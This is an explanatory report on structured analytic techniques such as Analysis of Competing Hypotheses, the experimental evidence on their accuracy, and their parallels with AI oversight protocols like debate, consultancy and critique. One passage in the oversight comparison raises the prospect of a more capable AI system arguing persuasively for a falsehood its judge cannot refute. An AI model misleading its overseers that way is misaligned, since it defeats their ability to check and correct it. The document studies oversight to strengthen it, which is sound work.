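# Evidence on Structured Analytic Techniques and What It Implies for AI Oversight

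## What structured analytic techniques and AI oversight protocols are

Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures that intelligence agencies teach their analysts, meant to make reasoning explicit and less biased. For instance, an analyst may fill in a table of evidence and hypotheses, or argue against a conclusion that the rest of the office accepts. AI oversight protocols are set procedures by which a person, or a weaker AI model, judges the output of a more capable AI system. Former intelligence officers devised most of the techniques, and AI researchers devised the protocols, for different users and different questions. Both are used when someone has to reach a judgement that they cannot reliably make unaided.

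### Three families of technique

The best-known US government guide to the techniques is the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), which sorts them into three families ("tradecraft" here means analysts' working methods). According to *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND Corporation study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, diagnostic techniques are meant to make assumptions and arguments explicit, contrarian techniques to challenge current thinking, and imaginative techniques to find new perspectives and scenarios.

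Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is the most famous diagnostic technique. The analyst scores each item of evidence against every hypothesis in a matrix and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Two simpler techniques, the key assumptions check and indicators, are also common. In a key assumptions check, analysts write down and question what they have taken for granted. When using indicators, they list observable signs of a change in advance and review the list at intervals to catch the change early.

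Devil's advocacy is one of the contrarian techniques. A manager assigns someone to argue against the favoured view, whether or not that person believes the argument. The CIA's *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* explains that the name comes from a Roman Catholic Church official whose job was to document every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood. Authentic dissent, by contrast, comes from someone who does hold the opposing view. Some agencies also keep a red cell, a standing team that challenges the organisation's prevailing judgements or tries to think as an adversary would.

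Structured brainstorming, one of the imaginative techniques, is a group discussion with rules for producing ideas. Analysts often use it when they begin work on a complex or disputed question.

### How agencies came to adopt them

Much of this goes back to Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, applied findings from cognitive psychology to the analyst's job. He argued that the mind copes badly with ambiguous information about many actors at once. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he wrote that most people cannot keep even three to seven hypotheses in mind while tracking how each new fact affects each one. Instead, they pick the answer that seems most likely, look for support, and stop when they find it. He proposed writing down the hypotheses and evidence to reduce the load on memory and slow down that first choice.

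The techniques were optional for some years. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) traces the change to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, both of which reviewers blamed partly on intelligence failures. In an October 2002 estimate, US agencies had told policymakers that Iraq had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The Senate's intelligence committee later concluded, in a passage quoted in a RAND report, that most of the estimate's major judgements were either overstated or not supported by the underlying reporting. The committee blamed "a series of failures, particularly in analytic tradecraft".

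Congress responded with the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. The two provisions that deal most directly with analytic method do not name structured techniques. Section 1017 requires the new Director of National Intelligence to put someone in charge of ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", which it glosses as "red-team analysis", and only "as appropriate". Section 1019 requires an official to regularly review whether finished intelligence, among other things, expresses uncertainty properly, keeps assumptions apart from evidence, and includes alternative analyses where appropriate. An agency could meet these requirements without using ACH. Accounts of the law sometimes overstate it. Mandel and colleagues, for example, write that it mandated the use of structured techniques.

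The agencies also spread the techniques themselves. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) produced its own *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) as a companion to the CIA's text and a reference for its foundation courses. Artner and colleagues cite a senior DIA officer who said that all new analysts learned four key techniques, and they describe 28 models and techniques that Marine Corps Intelligence developed for battlefield questions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set analytic standards for all the agencies in 2007 and revised them in 2015. Britain went through similar reforms, and its Ministry of Defence included ACH in its own handbook. Analysts used the techniques less consistently in daily work than the training might suggest. In interviews that Artner and colleagues held in 2014, almost everyone mentioned that many analysts found the techniques too slow, especially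 for reports due at short notice.

### Confirmation bias, base rates, diagnosticity and coherence

The case for the techniques, and most of the criticism of them, draws on four ideas from the study of judgement.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or overweight evidence for what one already believes. An analyst who thinks a country is building a bomb may treat its purchase of special metal tubes as proof without considering their other possible uses.

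Diagnosticity is how well an item of evidence separates one hypothesis from another. Heuer's example is a fever. A doctor can infer from it that the patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause fever. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) gives an example from intelligence work. A government that recalls its diplomats or puts its forces on alert may intend to attack or may hope to prevent an attack, so either action is less informative than it looks.

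A base rate is how common each possibility is before one considers the evidence of the case. Suppose that one in every hundred military exercises near a certain border is cover for an attack, and that the army cancels all leave before 90% of the attacks but before only 10% of the ordinary exercises. News arrives that the army has cancelled leave. It is tempting to put the chance of an attack near 90%, but the rule for combining the two kinds of information, Bayes' rule, gives a very different figure:

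odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The odds before the news were 1 to 99. The fraction in brackets is 90 ÷ 10, or 9, and measures the diagnosticity of the news. If the evidence fit both hypotheses equally well, the fraction would be 1 and the odds would not change. Multiplying gives odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%, so an attack is much more likely than before but still improbable.

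A person's probability judgements are coherent if they follow the rules of probability. If an analyst puts the chance that relations between two countries will improve at 40%, that they will worsen at 30% and that they will stay the same at 50%, the figures add up to 120%, so at least one must be wrong. Mandel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which undergraduates made this kind of error when estimating the chance of a terrorist attack. Their separate estimates for attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by anyone else added up, on average, to 2.4 times their estimate for terrorism as a whole.

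### What it means for a technique to work

The *Primer* asserts that ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data. Mandel and colleagues object that it cites no evidence for this. The sentence also leaves open what the technique is effective at, and there are at least five candidates:

- More accurate conclusions. A tester compares people's judgements with the truth, or with the probability that the evidence warrants, so somebody has to know the right answer.
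- More coherent probabilities. Here the tester needs no answer key, only the arithmetic.
- Less bias. The usual test is to vary something that should make no difference, such as the order in which people read the evidence, and to see whether their judgements shift.
- A wider range of possibilities considered, which a reviewer can assess from the hypotheses and outcomes that a finished analysis discusses.
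- Reasoning that others can check. The test is whether a second reader can follow the steps and find a mistake if there is one.

Improving one of these does not necessarily improve another. Someone who assigns 100% probability to a false hypothesis and 0% to every other is perfectly coherent. A procedure can also reduce a bias without improving conclusions, if it does so by making people discount evidence they had weighted correctly. Reasoning that can be checked is valuable in itself, though its conclusion may still be wrong. Heuer recommended ACH partly because the matrix leaves an audit trail, and readers who can see an analyst's assumptions can substitute different ones.

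Considering a broader range of possibilities can make forecasts less accurate. Artner and colleagues recount two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which writing out scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson replied that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show policymakers several futures they might face, not to predict which will happen. Both sides can be right, since Tetlock measured accuracy and Heuer and Pherson were defending breadth. But the breadth of an analysis is not evidence that its forecasts are good.

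Artner and colleagues also found some evidence that structured techniques broaden analysis. They read a small sample of publications from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. The minority that used the techniques covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the rest, although the logic behind particular techniques was not always clear to the reader. This is weak evidence even for breadth, because analysts chose whether to use a technique, and those who did may have had open-ended questions or more time.

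The agencies had very little evidence about whether the techniques made analysis more accurate. Their regular quality reviews do not try to assess whether analysis turned out to be correct, and Heuer remarked in 2009 that no part of the US intelligence community had the charter or the resources to test the techniques systematically. The techniques instead had face validity, because each one targets a known error of thought and appears to deal with it. The National Research Council wanted agencies to judge every method by its performance as well as its plausibility, in conditions as close as possible to an analyst's real work.

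### AI oversight protocols

People can check an AI system's answers to questions within their own competence. Checking gets harder as the system's knowledge outgrows theirs, and help is most useful on the harder questions. In the usual framing of this problem, set out in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a trusted judge, either a human or a weaker model, must decide which answers to accept from a powerful model that nobody has grounds to trust. The judge may use that model, or others like it, for help. Researchers call the search for procedures that make this possible "scalable oversight" because they want the procedures to keep working as models improve.

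In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The method depends on true arguments being systematically more persuasive to the judge than false ones.

In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer that it chooses or the experimenters assign, and the judge accepts or rejects that answer. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for debate, because the judge hears only one side.

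In critique, a model points out flaws in an answer, either its own or another system's, to help a judge assess it. The hope is that the judge can recognise an error once the model points it out, even if they would never have spotted it themselves.

In adversarial review, people or models that did not help produce a piece of work search it for errors and weak arguments. The work may be a single answer or a developer's whole case that its system is safe.

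The baseline for all of these is deference, which means accepting the system's answer without checking it. Deference is hard to beat when the system is usually right. If a system answers 90 of 100 two-choice questions correctly, a judge who always defers scores 90. A judge who uses a protocol to catch five of the ten wrong answers, but also rejects six right ones, scores 89. The baseline also depends on how researchers set up the experiment. In many consultancy experiments, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores only 50%. A protocol can therefore beat consultancy in an experiment and still do worse than deference to a system that is usually right.

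### Why compare the two

Structured analytic techniques and AI oversight protocols are both meant to make up for a judge's limits, and some of those limits are the same. Recchia and colleagues expect confirmation bias in people who check AI answers, since a judge who believes the system is highly competent will tend to read its arguments charitably. They also expect automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to signs that it is wrong. The remedies are also similar. A debate puts rival answers side by side, as an ACH matrix does, and an AI system assigned an answer to defend is in much the same position as a devil's advocate.

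Differences between the two could undermine the comparison. An analyst mostly applies a technique to her own reasoning, or to that of colleagues who know about as much as she does. The judge in an oversight protocol hears arguments from an AI system that may know far more than the judge, and may argue better for a falsehood than the judge can argue against it. Intelligence work offers a partial precedent, because its sources sometimes lie. Heuer warned analysts not to dismiss the possibility of deception merely because they had seen no sign of it, since a well-planned deception leaves few signs.

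The two fields also have different kinds of evidence. Intelligence agencies have long used structured analytic techniques under deadlines and office politics, but there are few measurements of whether the techniques improved their conclusions. Oversight researchers have mostly run short experiments on questions whose answers they already knew. This lets them measure accuracy directly, but they learn little about how well a protocol would work in an organisation's routine work.

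## How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works, and a trial with 50 British analysts

In one of the few direct tests of a structured technique, researchers gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem with a calculable answer. They had half of the analysts solve it with Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which uses a table of evidence to rank the hypotheses.

### The eight steps

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer sets out the procedure as follows:

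1. Identify the hypotheses. Ideally, analysts with different backgrounds propose them together, and nobody judges how likely they are until the list is complete. A hypothesis that merely lacks support stays on the list until there is positive evidence against it.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. The list includes the analyst's own assumptions, and also anything that ought to be visible if a hypothesis were true but is not. If an army has not taken the usual steps before an attack, that belongs on the list.
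3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and delete evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Draw tentative conclusions. Work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely.
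6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and consider what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are relative to one another, and explain why the weaker ones lost.
8. List future events that would suggest the situation is taking a different course.

Heuer considered step 3 perhaps the most important, because it reverses the usual habit of taking one hypothesis and looking for evidence that fits it. He illustrated it with invented evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein fits every hypothesis, since he might say one thing and do another, so it has no diagnostic value. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate, so they help to separate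 the hypotheses. An analyst who looked only for support for a favourite hypothesis might have counted both as evidence for it.

Heuer left the notation in the matrix to the analyst. Fixed numbers appear in a later computer program, which Heuer, Good and colleagues (2004), in *ACH0*, describe as an experimental aid to the method. Its simpler scoring rule is:

score of a hypothesis = the sum, over all items of evidence, of weight × rating

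The rating is −2 if the item is very inconsistent with the hypothesis, −1 if it is inconsistent, and 0 in every other case, including when the item strongly supports the hypothesis. The weight is 2 for high-quality evidence, 1 for medium and ½ for low. The hypothesis with the score closest to zero ranks first.

Heuer did not want analysts to apply such a count mechanically. He called the ranking by number of minuses rough, and wrote that the matrix "should not dictate the conclusion". In his view, an analyst who disagreed with the matrix had presumably left something out of it and should add it. The training in the British trial was more definite, and the instructions on the response sheet were to add up the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis and rank the hypotheses by the totals.

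### Objections to the scoring rule

The rule ignores evidence in favour of a hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues give an example with five items of evidence. Hypothesis A scores +2 on four of them and −2 on the fifth. Hypothesis B scores 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks B first because B's −1 is closer to zero than A's −2, even though four of the five items fit A very well and hardly bear on B.

Heuer's reason for the rule was that anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. This is a good reason to ignore evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well, as Bayes' rule also does, but not evidence that one hypothesis makes very likely and another only fairly likely. Heuer's rule does capture some support indirectly, since an item that strongly favours A will often be inconsistent with B and so count against B. But if the item is compatible with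 B, both hypotheses score 0 and the scores no longer show that it favours A.

Heuer also appealed to the scientific method, which he described as rejecting hypotheses and only tentatively accepting those that survive. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this rests on a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper's point concerned universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes but no number of white swans can prove. Intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular claims, such as that Iran is developing a nuclear weapon. Hardly any single report could refute that claim outright, because reports can be mistaken and unlikely things happen. Evidence against such a claim makes it less probable, just as evidence for it makes it more probable, and there is no logical reason to count only the evidence against it.

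The eight steps also don't include checking base rates, meaning how common each possibility was to begin with. An analyst could enter a base rate in the matrix as an item of evidence, since Heuer wanted analysts to list every factor that affects the judgement. The scoring rule would then treat it like any other row, even if one possibility was far more common than the others.

Another problem is that neither the method nor the US government's guide to it defines "consistent". Mandel and colleagues list several things an analyst might take it to mean: the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, whether one is plausible or necessary given the other, or whether the two seem to resemble each other. The first two are easy to confuse and can differ enormously. Heuer's chapter offers the first as an optional refinement, in which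 the analyst enters that probability in each cell. The objection would be much weaker if this were the standard procedure.

Even analysts who agree on a meaning may draw the line between −1 and −2 in different places. Suppose three analysts think five items count weakly against hypothesis A and three items count somewhat more strongly against B. They all give A a total of −5. The first analyst uses −2 freely and gives B −6, the second gives it −5, and the third, who reserves −2 for extreme cases, gives it −3. The first therefore favours A, the third favours B and the second has a tie, although all three read the evidence the same way. Mandel and colleagues constructed this example, though their text mistakenly swaps the first and third verdicts.

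Finally, the count assumes that pieces of evidence are independent. Two reports that go back to the same informant would count as two separate pieces. Heuer and his co-developers warned users of the program that entering dependent evidence could produce misleading results.

### The four tribes

We can work through this in numbers using the trial's task. Analysts read about Zuma, a fictional region with four tribes: the Acanda (5% of the population), the Bango (20%), the Conda (30%) and the Dengo (45%). Their government has captured a randomly chosen inhabitant and wants to know which tribe he belongs to. He has taken a truth serum, so his answers are accurate. The analysts learn twelve facts about him, which psychologists call cues, and how common each trait is in each tribe.

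The table below gives, for each cue, the chance that a member of each tribe would match the prisoner. For example, 90% of the Acanda practise a religion and the prisoner does not, so the chance of a match is 10%. The figures in brackets are ACH ratings, based on cut-offs chosen here only for illustration. The rating is −2 if the chance is 10% or less, −1 if it is above 10% but below 50%, and 0 otherwise.

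| The prisoner | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is under 40 | 10% (−2) | 10% (−2) | 90% (0) | 90% (0) |
| does not practise a religion | 10% (−2) | 10% (−2) | 90% (0) | 90% (0) |
| uses social media | 75% (0) | 50% (0) | 25% (−1) | 50% (0) |
| is not from a large family | 75% (0) | 50% (0) | 25% (−1) | 50% (0) |
| speaks Zebin | 50% (0) | 75% (0) | 50% (0) | 25% (−1) |
| was not educated to age 16 | 50% (0) | 75% (0) | 50% (0) | 25% (−1) |
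| is employed | 25% (−1) | 25% (−1) | 10% (−2) | 10% (−2) |
| is not of high social and economic status | 25% (−1) | 25% (−1) | 10% (−2) | 10% (−2) |
| speaks Zimban | 75% (0) | 25% (−1) | 75% (0) | 25% (−1) |
| has no political affiliation | 25% (−1) | 75% (0) | 25% (−1) | 75% (0) |
| wears traditional clothing | 75% (0) | 50% (0) | 60% (0) | 40% (−1) |
| does not have fair skin | 75% (0) | 50% (0) | 60% (0) | 40% (−1) |
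| **ACH total** | **−7** | **−7** | **−7** | **−9** |
| **Probability, ignoring base rates** | **36%** | **16%** | **33%** | **15%** |
| **Probability, using base rates** | **8%** | **15%** | **46%** | **31%** |

The probabilities come from Bayes' theorem. If the traits are independent within each tribe, the chance that a member of a tribe matches the prisoner on all twelve is the product of the twelve percentages in that tribe's column. That product is about 9.3 in a million for the Acanda, 4.1 for the Bango, 8.5 for the Conda and 3.8 for the Dengo. On the cues alone, the Acanda are the most likely tribe, at 36%, slightly ahead of the Conda.

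But the Acanda are a very small tribe. Multiplying each figure by the tribe's share of the population gives 0.46, 0.82, 2.56 and 1.71, which add up to 5.56. Dividing each product by this total gives the last row of the table. The prisoner is most likely a Conda, with a probability of 46%. The odds lead to the same result. There are six Conda for every Acanda, and the cues favour the Acanda by only 1.09 to 1, so the odds after the evidence are still about 5.5 to 1 in favour of the Conda.

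With these cut-offs, ACH produces a three-way tie for first place and puts the Dengo last, though they are the second most likely tribe. Two of the faults described above contribute to this. The total leaves out the Dengo's share of the population, which is their main advantage. They also lose two points because 40% is below the cut-off of 50%. If the cut-off were 40%, they would also score −7 and all four tribes would tie.

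Counting the supporting evidence would help somewhat. Suppose an analyst also gives +2 for a chance of 90% or more and +1 for a chance above 50% but below 90%. The totals become −2 for the Acanda, −4 for the Bango, 0 for the Conda and −4 for the Dengo. The Conda now correctly come first, but the Dengo still tie for last. The scores can't reflect the fact that there are nine times as many Dengo as Acanda, because the cues don't contain that information.

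The "correct" answer is less secure than it appears because it assumes that the cues are independent. The cues come in pairs, and in five of the six pairs both rows of the table are identical. In the extreme case where the two traits in each of those five pairs always went together, the second trait would add no information, and the Conda and the Dengo would tie at 38%. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not require independence, but they consider the assumption reasonable because nothing in the analysts' answers suggested that they had thought about links between cues. That is a reason to believe the analysts also assumed independence, but an analyst would not have been wrong to consider whether employment and social status go together.

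### How the analysts did

The 50 analysts were taking a regular training course at a British intelligence organisation. They were 28 years old on average and had worked as analysts for an average of 14 months. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of them to take a half-day class in ACH and then use its eight steps on the task. The other 25 took the class after the task and could use any approach they liked, but the researchers told them to consider the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic items and explain why the alternatives failed. The trial therefore compared ACH with a few sensible prompts, which is a harder test for ACH than a comparison with no guidance.

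Everyone then gave a probability for each tribe. Mandel and colleagues measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between an analyst's four probabilities and the four calculated with Bayes' theorem. A perfect analyst would have an error of 0, and one who knew nothing and answered 25% for every tribe would have an error of about 0.13.

The average error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it. If ACH had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 14% of the time (p = .14), so this is weak evidence that ACH made analysts less accurate. Both groups did better than numbers drawn at random, which had an error of 0.33, but on average both did worse than the uninformative answer of assigning 25% to each of the four possibilities.

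Much of the error arose because the probabilities the analysts gave the four tribes added up to far more than 100%. The average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it, another difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .13). Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, and the undergraduates who estimated the chance of a terrorist attack showed it too. When the same analysts judged only whether the prisoner came from a hostile tribe (Acanda or Conda) or a friendly one (Bango or Dengo), their two probabilities added up to 95% with ACH and 98% without it.

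Mandel and colleagues also compared each analyst's ranking of the hypotheses with the correct one, because a defender of ACH might object that the method is meant to rank hypotheses, not to produce exact probabilities. The average correlation was .29 with ACH and .24 without it, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The difference between the groups was negligible, and both correlations are low.

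### What they did with the technique

In a second paper on the same trial, *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) coded the participants' written reasoning to examine how the analysts reached their answers. Some figures for the group without ACH cover fewer than 25 people because not everyone wrote enough to code.

| What the analyst did | With ACH | Without ACH |
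|---|---|---|
| Considered all twelve cues | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took some account of how diagnostic the cues were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was to changes in assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Counted only the evidence against each tribe | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
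| Tied two or more tribes | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Chose the Conda as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH did change how analysts worked. Those who used it overlooked fewer cues, paid more attention to diagnosticity and questioned their conclusions much more often. ACH is meant to instil these habits, among others, and the differences are too large to put down to chance.

Analysts using ACH were, however, less likely to use the base rates, although everyone had been given the tribes' shares of the population. Only 3 of the 25 analysts with ACH made some use of these figures, compared with 13 of the 25 without it. This difference is also unlikely to be chance (p = .002), and it is the most worrying result for the technique. A checklist directs attention to the items on it, and this one seems to have drawn attention away from figures that determined the answer.

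The ties are less surprising, because ACH reduces percentages to a handful of ratings. In the illustration above, three tribes tied even though their chances of matching the prisoner on each cue were quite different. ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, but it produced a tie for 20 of the 25 analysts who used it.

Few analysts applied ACH as taught. Only 5 of the 25 followed the central rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe, while 19 added up the evidence for and against. Eleven reordered their matrix by diagnosticity as instructed, and another nine deleted some rows instead. Only one applied the ratings consistently from one cue to the next. In nine cases the final conclusion did not match the analyst's own revised matrix, which undermines the idea that a matrix leaves a reliable audit trail. Heuer allowed analysts to overrule the matrix, but he expected them to go back and record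 the missing factor.

Some of the analysts in the group without ACH used similar methods anyway. Fourteen of the 25 drew a matrix with the tribes as columns and the cues as rows, and two more drew one the other way round. Twenty used a scoring system. Eight of these added up the percentages for each tribe or did something similar, and the other twelve gave points for matches. This similarity between the two groups would make any benefit or harm from ACH harder to detect.

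Because analysts departed from the scoring rule, the trial measured the effect of teaching them ACH and telling them to use it, not the effect of following the rule exactly. The measured effect is what an agency that buys the training needs to know. There is little reason to think that following the rule more strictly would have helped on this problem, since adding up the evidence on both sides, as most of the analysts did, is more defensible.

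Dhami and colleagues also looked for confirmation bias, the fault that ACH was designed to correct, and found mixed results. Analysts in both groups considered all four tribes, and few looked only at supporting evidence. Those using ACH proposed 68 future observations that might bear on their conclusion, of which 22 would support it, 19 would contradict it and the rest were neutral. But the task didn't give analysts a favourite hypothesis at the start, and there was little confirmation bias for ACH to remove.

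### Better ratings of the evidence, but no better answers

ACH had its clearest success with the usefulness of individual cues. After giving their probabilities, the analysts rated how useful each cue had been. Mandel and colleagues compared the ratings with each cue's probability gain, which is the amount by which learning the cue improves one's chance of guessing the tribe correctly:

probability gain = chance of a correct best guess with the cue − chance of a correct best guess without it

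Without any cues, the best guess is Dengo, which is right 45% of the time. Learning whether the prisoner is under 40 raises accuracy to 58.5%, a gain of 13.5 points, because the best guess is then Dengo if he is and Bango if he is not. Learning whether he wears traditional clothing adds nothing, because Dengo remains as good a guess as any either way.

The correlation between the analysts' ratings and the true gains was .68 with ACH and .17 without it, a difference far larger than chance would produce. Rating each cue against every tribe, as step 3 requires, evidently helped analysts see which cues mattered.

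However, this did not make their answers more accurate. Among the analysts who used ACH, those who rated the cues well made errors almost as large as those who rated them badly (a correlation of −.10). Among the others, those who rated the cues well tended to make smaller errors (−.42). Mandel and colleagues suggest that people trained in ACH learn to examine each item of evidence carefully but also learn a poor rule for combining the items. This explanation fits the design of the technique, but they call it speculative and had not predicted the result. With 25 people in each group, the two correlations are so uncertain that the difference between them may not be real.

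The task itself may also be part of the explanation. Two of the four cues with the highest probability gain are speaking Zimban and having a political affiliation. The table shows that these two cancel out exactly for this prisoner, because every tribe has one match of 75% and one of 25%. Knowing that the cues are useful in general therefore did not help in his case.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

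Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the probabilities after the analysts had given them. Their first method, coherentization, replaces a set of probabilities with the closest set that adds up to 100%. Closeness is the straight-line distance between the two sets, treated as points in space. If an analyst answers 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so the method subtracts 5 percentage points from each to get 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer.

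This adjustment reduced the average error of all 50 analysts by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. The improvement was greater for those who had used ACH, because their totals had been further from 100%, and it left almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups. So any disadvantage ACH had in this sample came from inflated totals, which simple arithmetic can correct. Dividing each probability by the total worked slightly better, giving an error of 0.13.

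The second method was to average the corrected probabilities of several analysts. Averaging all 50 reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original figure. Most of the gain came from averaging two or three analysts' probabilities. Giving more weight to the analysts whose original probabilities were more coherent brought no further improvement.

These are large reductions, but from a poor starting point. After the first correction, the average analyst still did no better than someone who answers 25% for each tribe. Mandel and colleagues also warn against treating the further drop in error from averaging as the wisdom of a crowd. When they averaged sets of random numbers, the error fell by a comparable amount, because random answers average out to about 25% for each tribe, which happens to be fairly close to the truth in this task.

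The rankings give better evidence that the analysts had real knowledge. Averaging the answers of more analysts brought the order of the four tribes steadily closer to the correct one, but averaging random numbers did not. Individual analysts apparently knew a little about which tribes were more likely, and averaging removed some of the noise that hid this knowledge. The general case for averaging rests on forecasting research with many more questions.

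Both methods need numerical probabilities, and the first also needs a complete list of hypotheses that exclude one another. Analysts often have neither, since they tend to express likelihood in words and the true hypothesis may not be on anyone's list.

### What a sample of 50 can show

The textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* warns that small samples may lead researchers to conclude wrongly that an intervention does not work. With 25 people in each group, a trial has only about a 40% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). The analyst trial would have needed about 85 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy as large as the one observed. The researchers could not recruit more people because the organisation changed its training.

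The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error, which is more informative than the p-value, runs from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it. On this task, the trial is good evidence against a large benefit, because even at the favourable end of the interval ACH would have removed only about a tenth of the error that analysts made without it. But the interval includes zero, so the trial does not establish that ACH makes people less accurate. Mandel and colleagues go somewhat further when they write that analysts who did not use ACH "performed better", which is true of the 50 analysts in the trial but may not be true of analysts in general.

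The trial supports firmer conclusions about how analysts worked, because the differences in use of base rates, attention to diagnosticity and ratings of the cues were all large enough to show up clearly in a small sample.

The other main limitation, which more participants would not have removed, is that everyone worked on the same problem with the same answer. A rule of thumb would have looked good if it happened to favour the Conda and bad if it favoured the Dengo. The problem also left out much of what ACH is for, since the analysts did not have to think of the hypotheses, notice missing evidence or consider whether someone was deceiving them. Both papers argue that a technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. This is reasonable for the scoring rule, which does not improve when the evidence gets worse. It is less convincing for the first two steps, because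 their main value would lie in raising a possibility that nobody had considered, and the instructions had already supplied all four hypotheses. Later experiments have used other problems and more people. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports one with 227 participants and unreliable evidence.

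## Other tests of competing-hypotheses analysis and the dispute over their meaning

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes ACH as a "surprisingly effective, proven process". The earliest controlled test that later researchers cite came out in 2000, a year after his book. Researchers have since tested ACH on intelligence analysts, law students and members of the public. Two early experiments found that it helped in some conditions. The later and mostly larger ones found no overall benefit, though ACH's defenders reply that none of them much resembles intelligence work.

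### The first two tests

Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, ran the 2000 test with analysts at the military's regional intelligence centres, comparing structured hypothesis testing with their usual methods on two problems. According to Artner and colleagues, the structured method markedly improved accuracy on one problem and had little effect on the other. Two problems are too few to show whether ACH suits certain kinds of question or whether one of the results was luck. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) nonetheless reported that Folker had found a significant advantage for ACH over less formal approaches.

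Folker measured whether analysts got the right answer. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, its original purpose. They randomly assigned half of 24 employees of a large research company to use ACH. Twelve of the 24 had worked as intelligence analysts. Participants judged what caused a fatal explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The Navy had considered three explanations: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction caused a spark, or the gun captain planted a device.

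Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15, and after each round they divided 100 points among the explanations. They also rated how strongly each item supported or contradicted each explanation. Everyone read the same evidence, so people who already favoured an explanation should not have rated the next round as more supportive of it than other people did. The researchers therefore measured bias as the correlation between confidence in an explanation and ratings of the next round of evidence, which would be about 0 in an unbiased group.

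| Correlation between confidence and later ratings | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | .28 (12 people) | .36 (12 people) |
| No experience as analysts | .19 (7 people) | .77 (5 people) |
| Experience as analysts | .30 (5 people) | .18 (7 people) |

Over the whole sample, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. ACH seems to have greatly reduced bias in people with no experience as analysts but not reduced it at all in people with that experience.

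The result for the novices is weaker than it looks. The researchers reported that chance would produce such a difference less than once in a thousand times. But each person rated three explanations in three rounds, and the test treated groups of seven and five people as 63 and 45 separate observations, even though ratings from the same person are not independent. The researchers had also not planned to compare analysts with novices, and they called the presence of 12 analysts in the sample fortuitous.

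Participants sometimes treated an item as evidence for or against an explanation when the researchers had judged it irrelevant. In the last three rounds, people without ACH made 78 such misreadings and took the item as support in 61 of them. People with ACH made 101 and took the item as support in 53. ACH also, then, removed a tendency to see irrelevant items as support, though it did not reduce the number of misreadings. The tendency was not confirmation bias, because it was unrelated to which explanation a person preferred.

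Nobody has conclusively established why the turret exploded, so the experiment could not measure accuracy. The same team later published it in a journal under the same title (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008), so reviewers who cite both versions are citing a single experiment with 24 people.

### Repeated and unreliable evidence

Later experiments used larger samples and looked at how people combine evidence. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) asked 147 Canadians to act as analysts and judge the probabilities of three hypotheses. The ACH users gave probabilities before and after applying the technique. According to Karvetski and Mandel's summary, the probabilities became less coherent after ACH, and the ACH users were no more accurate than a control group. Averages of several people's answers were more accurate before ACH than after it, and the gap grew with the number of people averaged.

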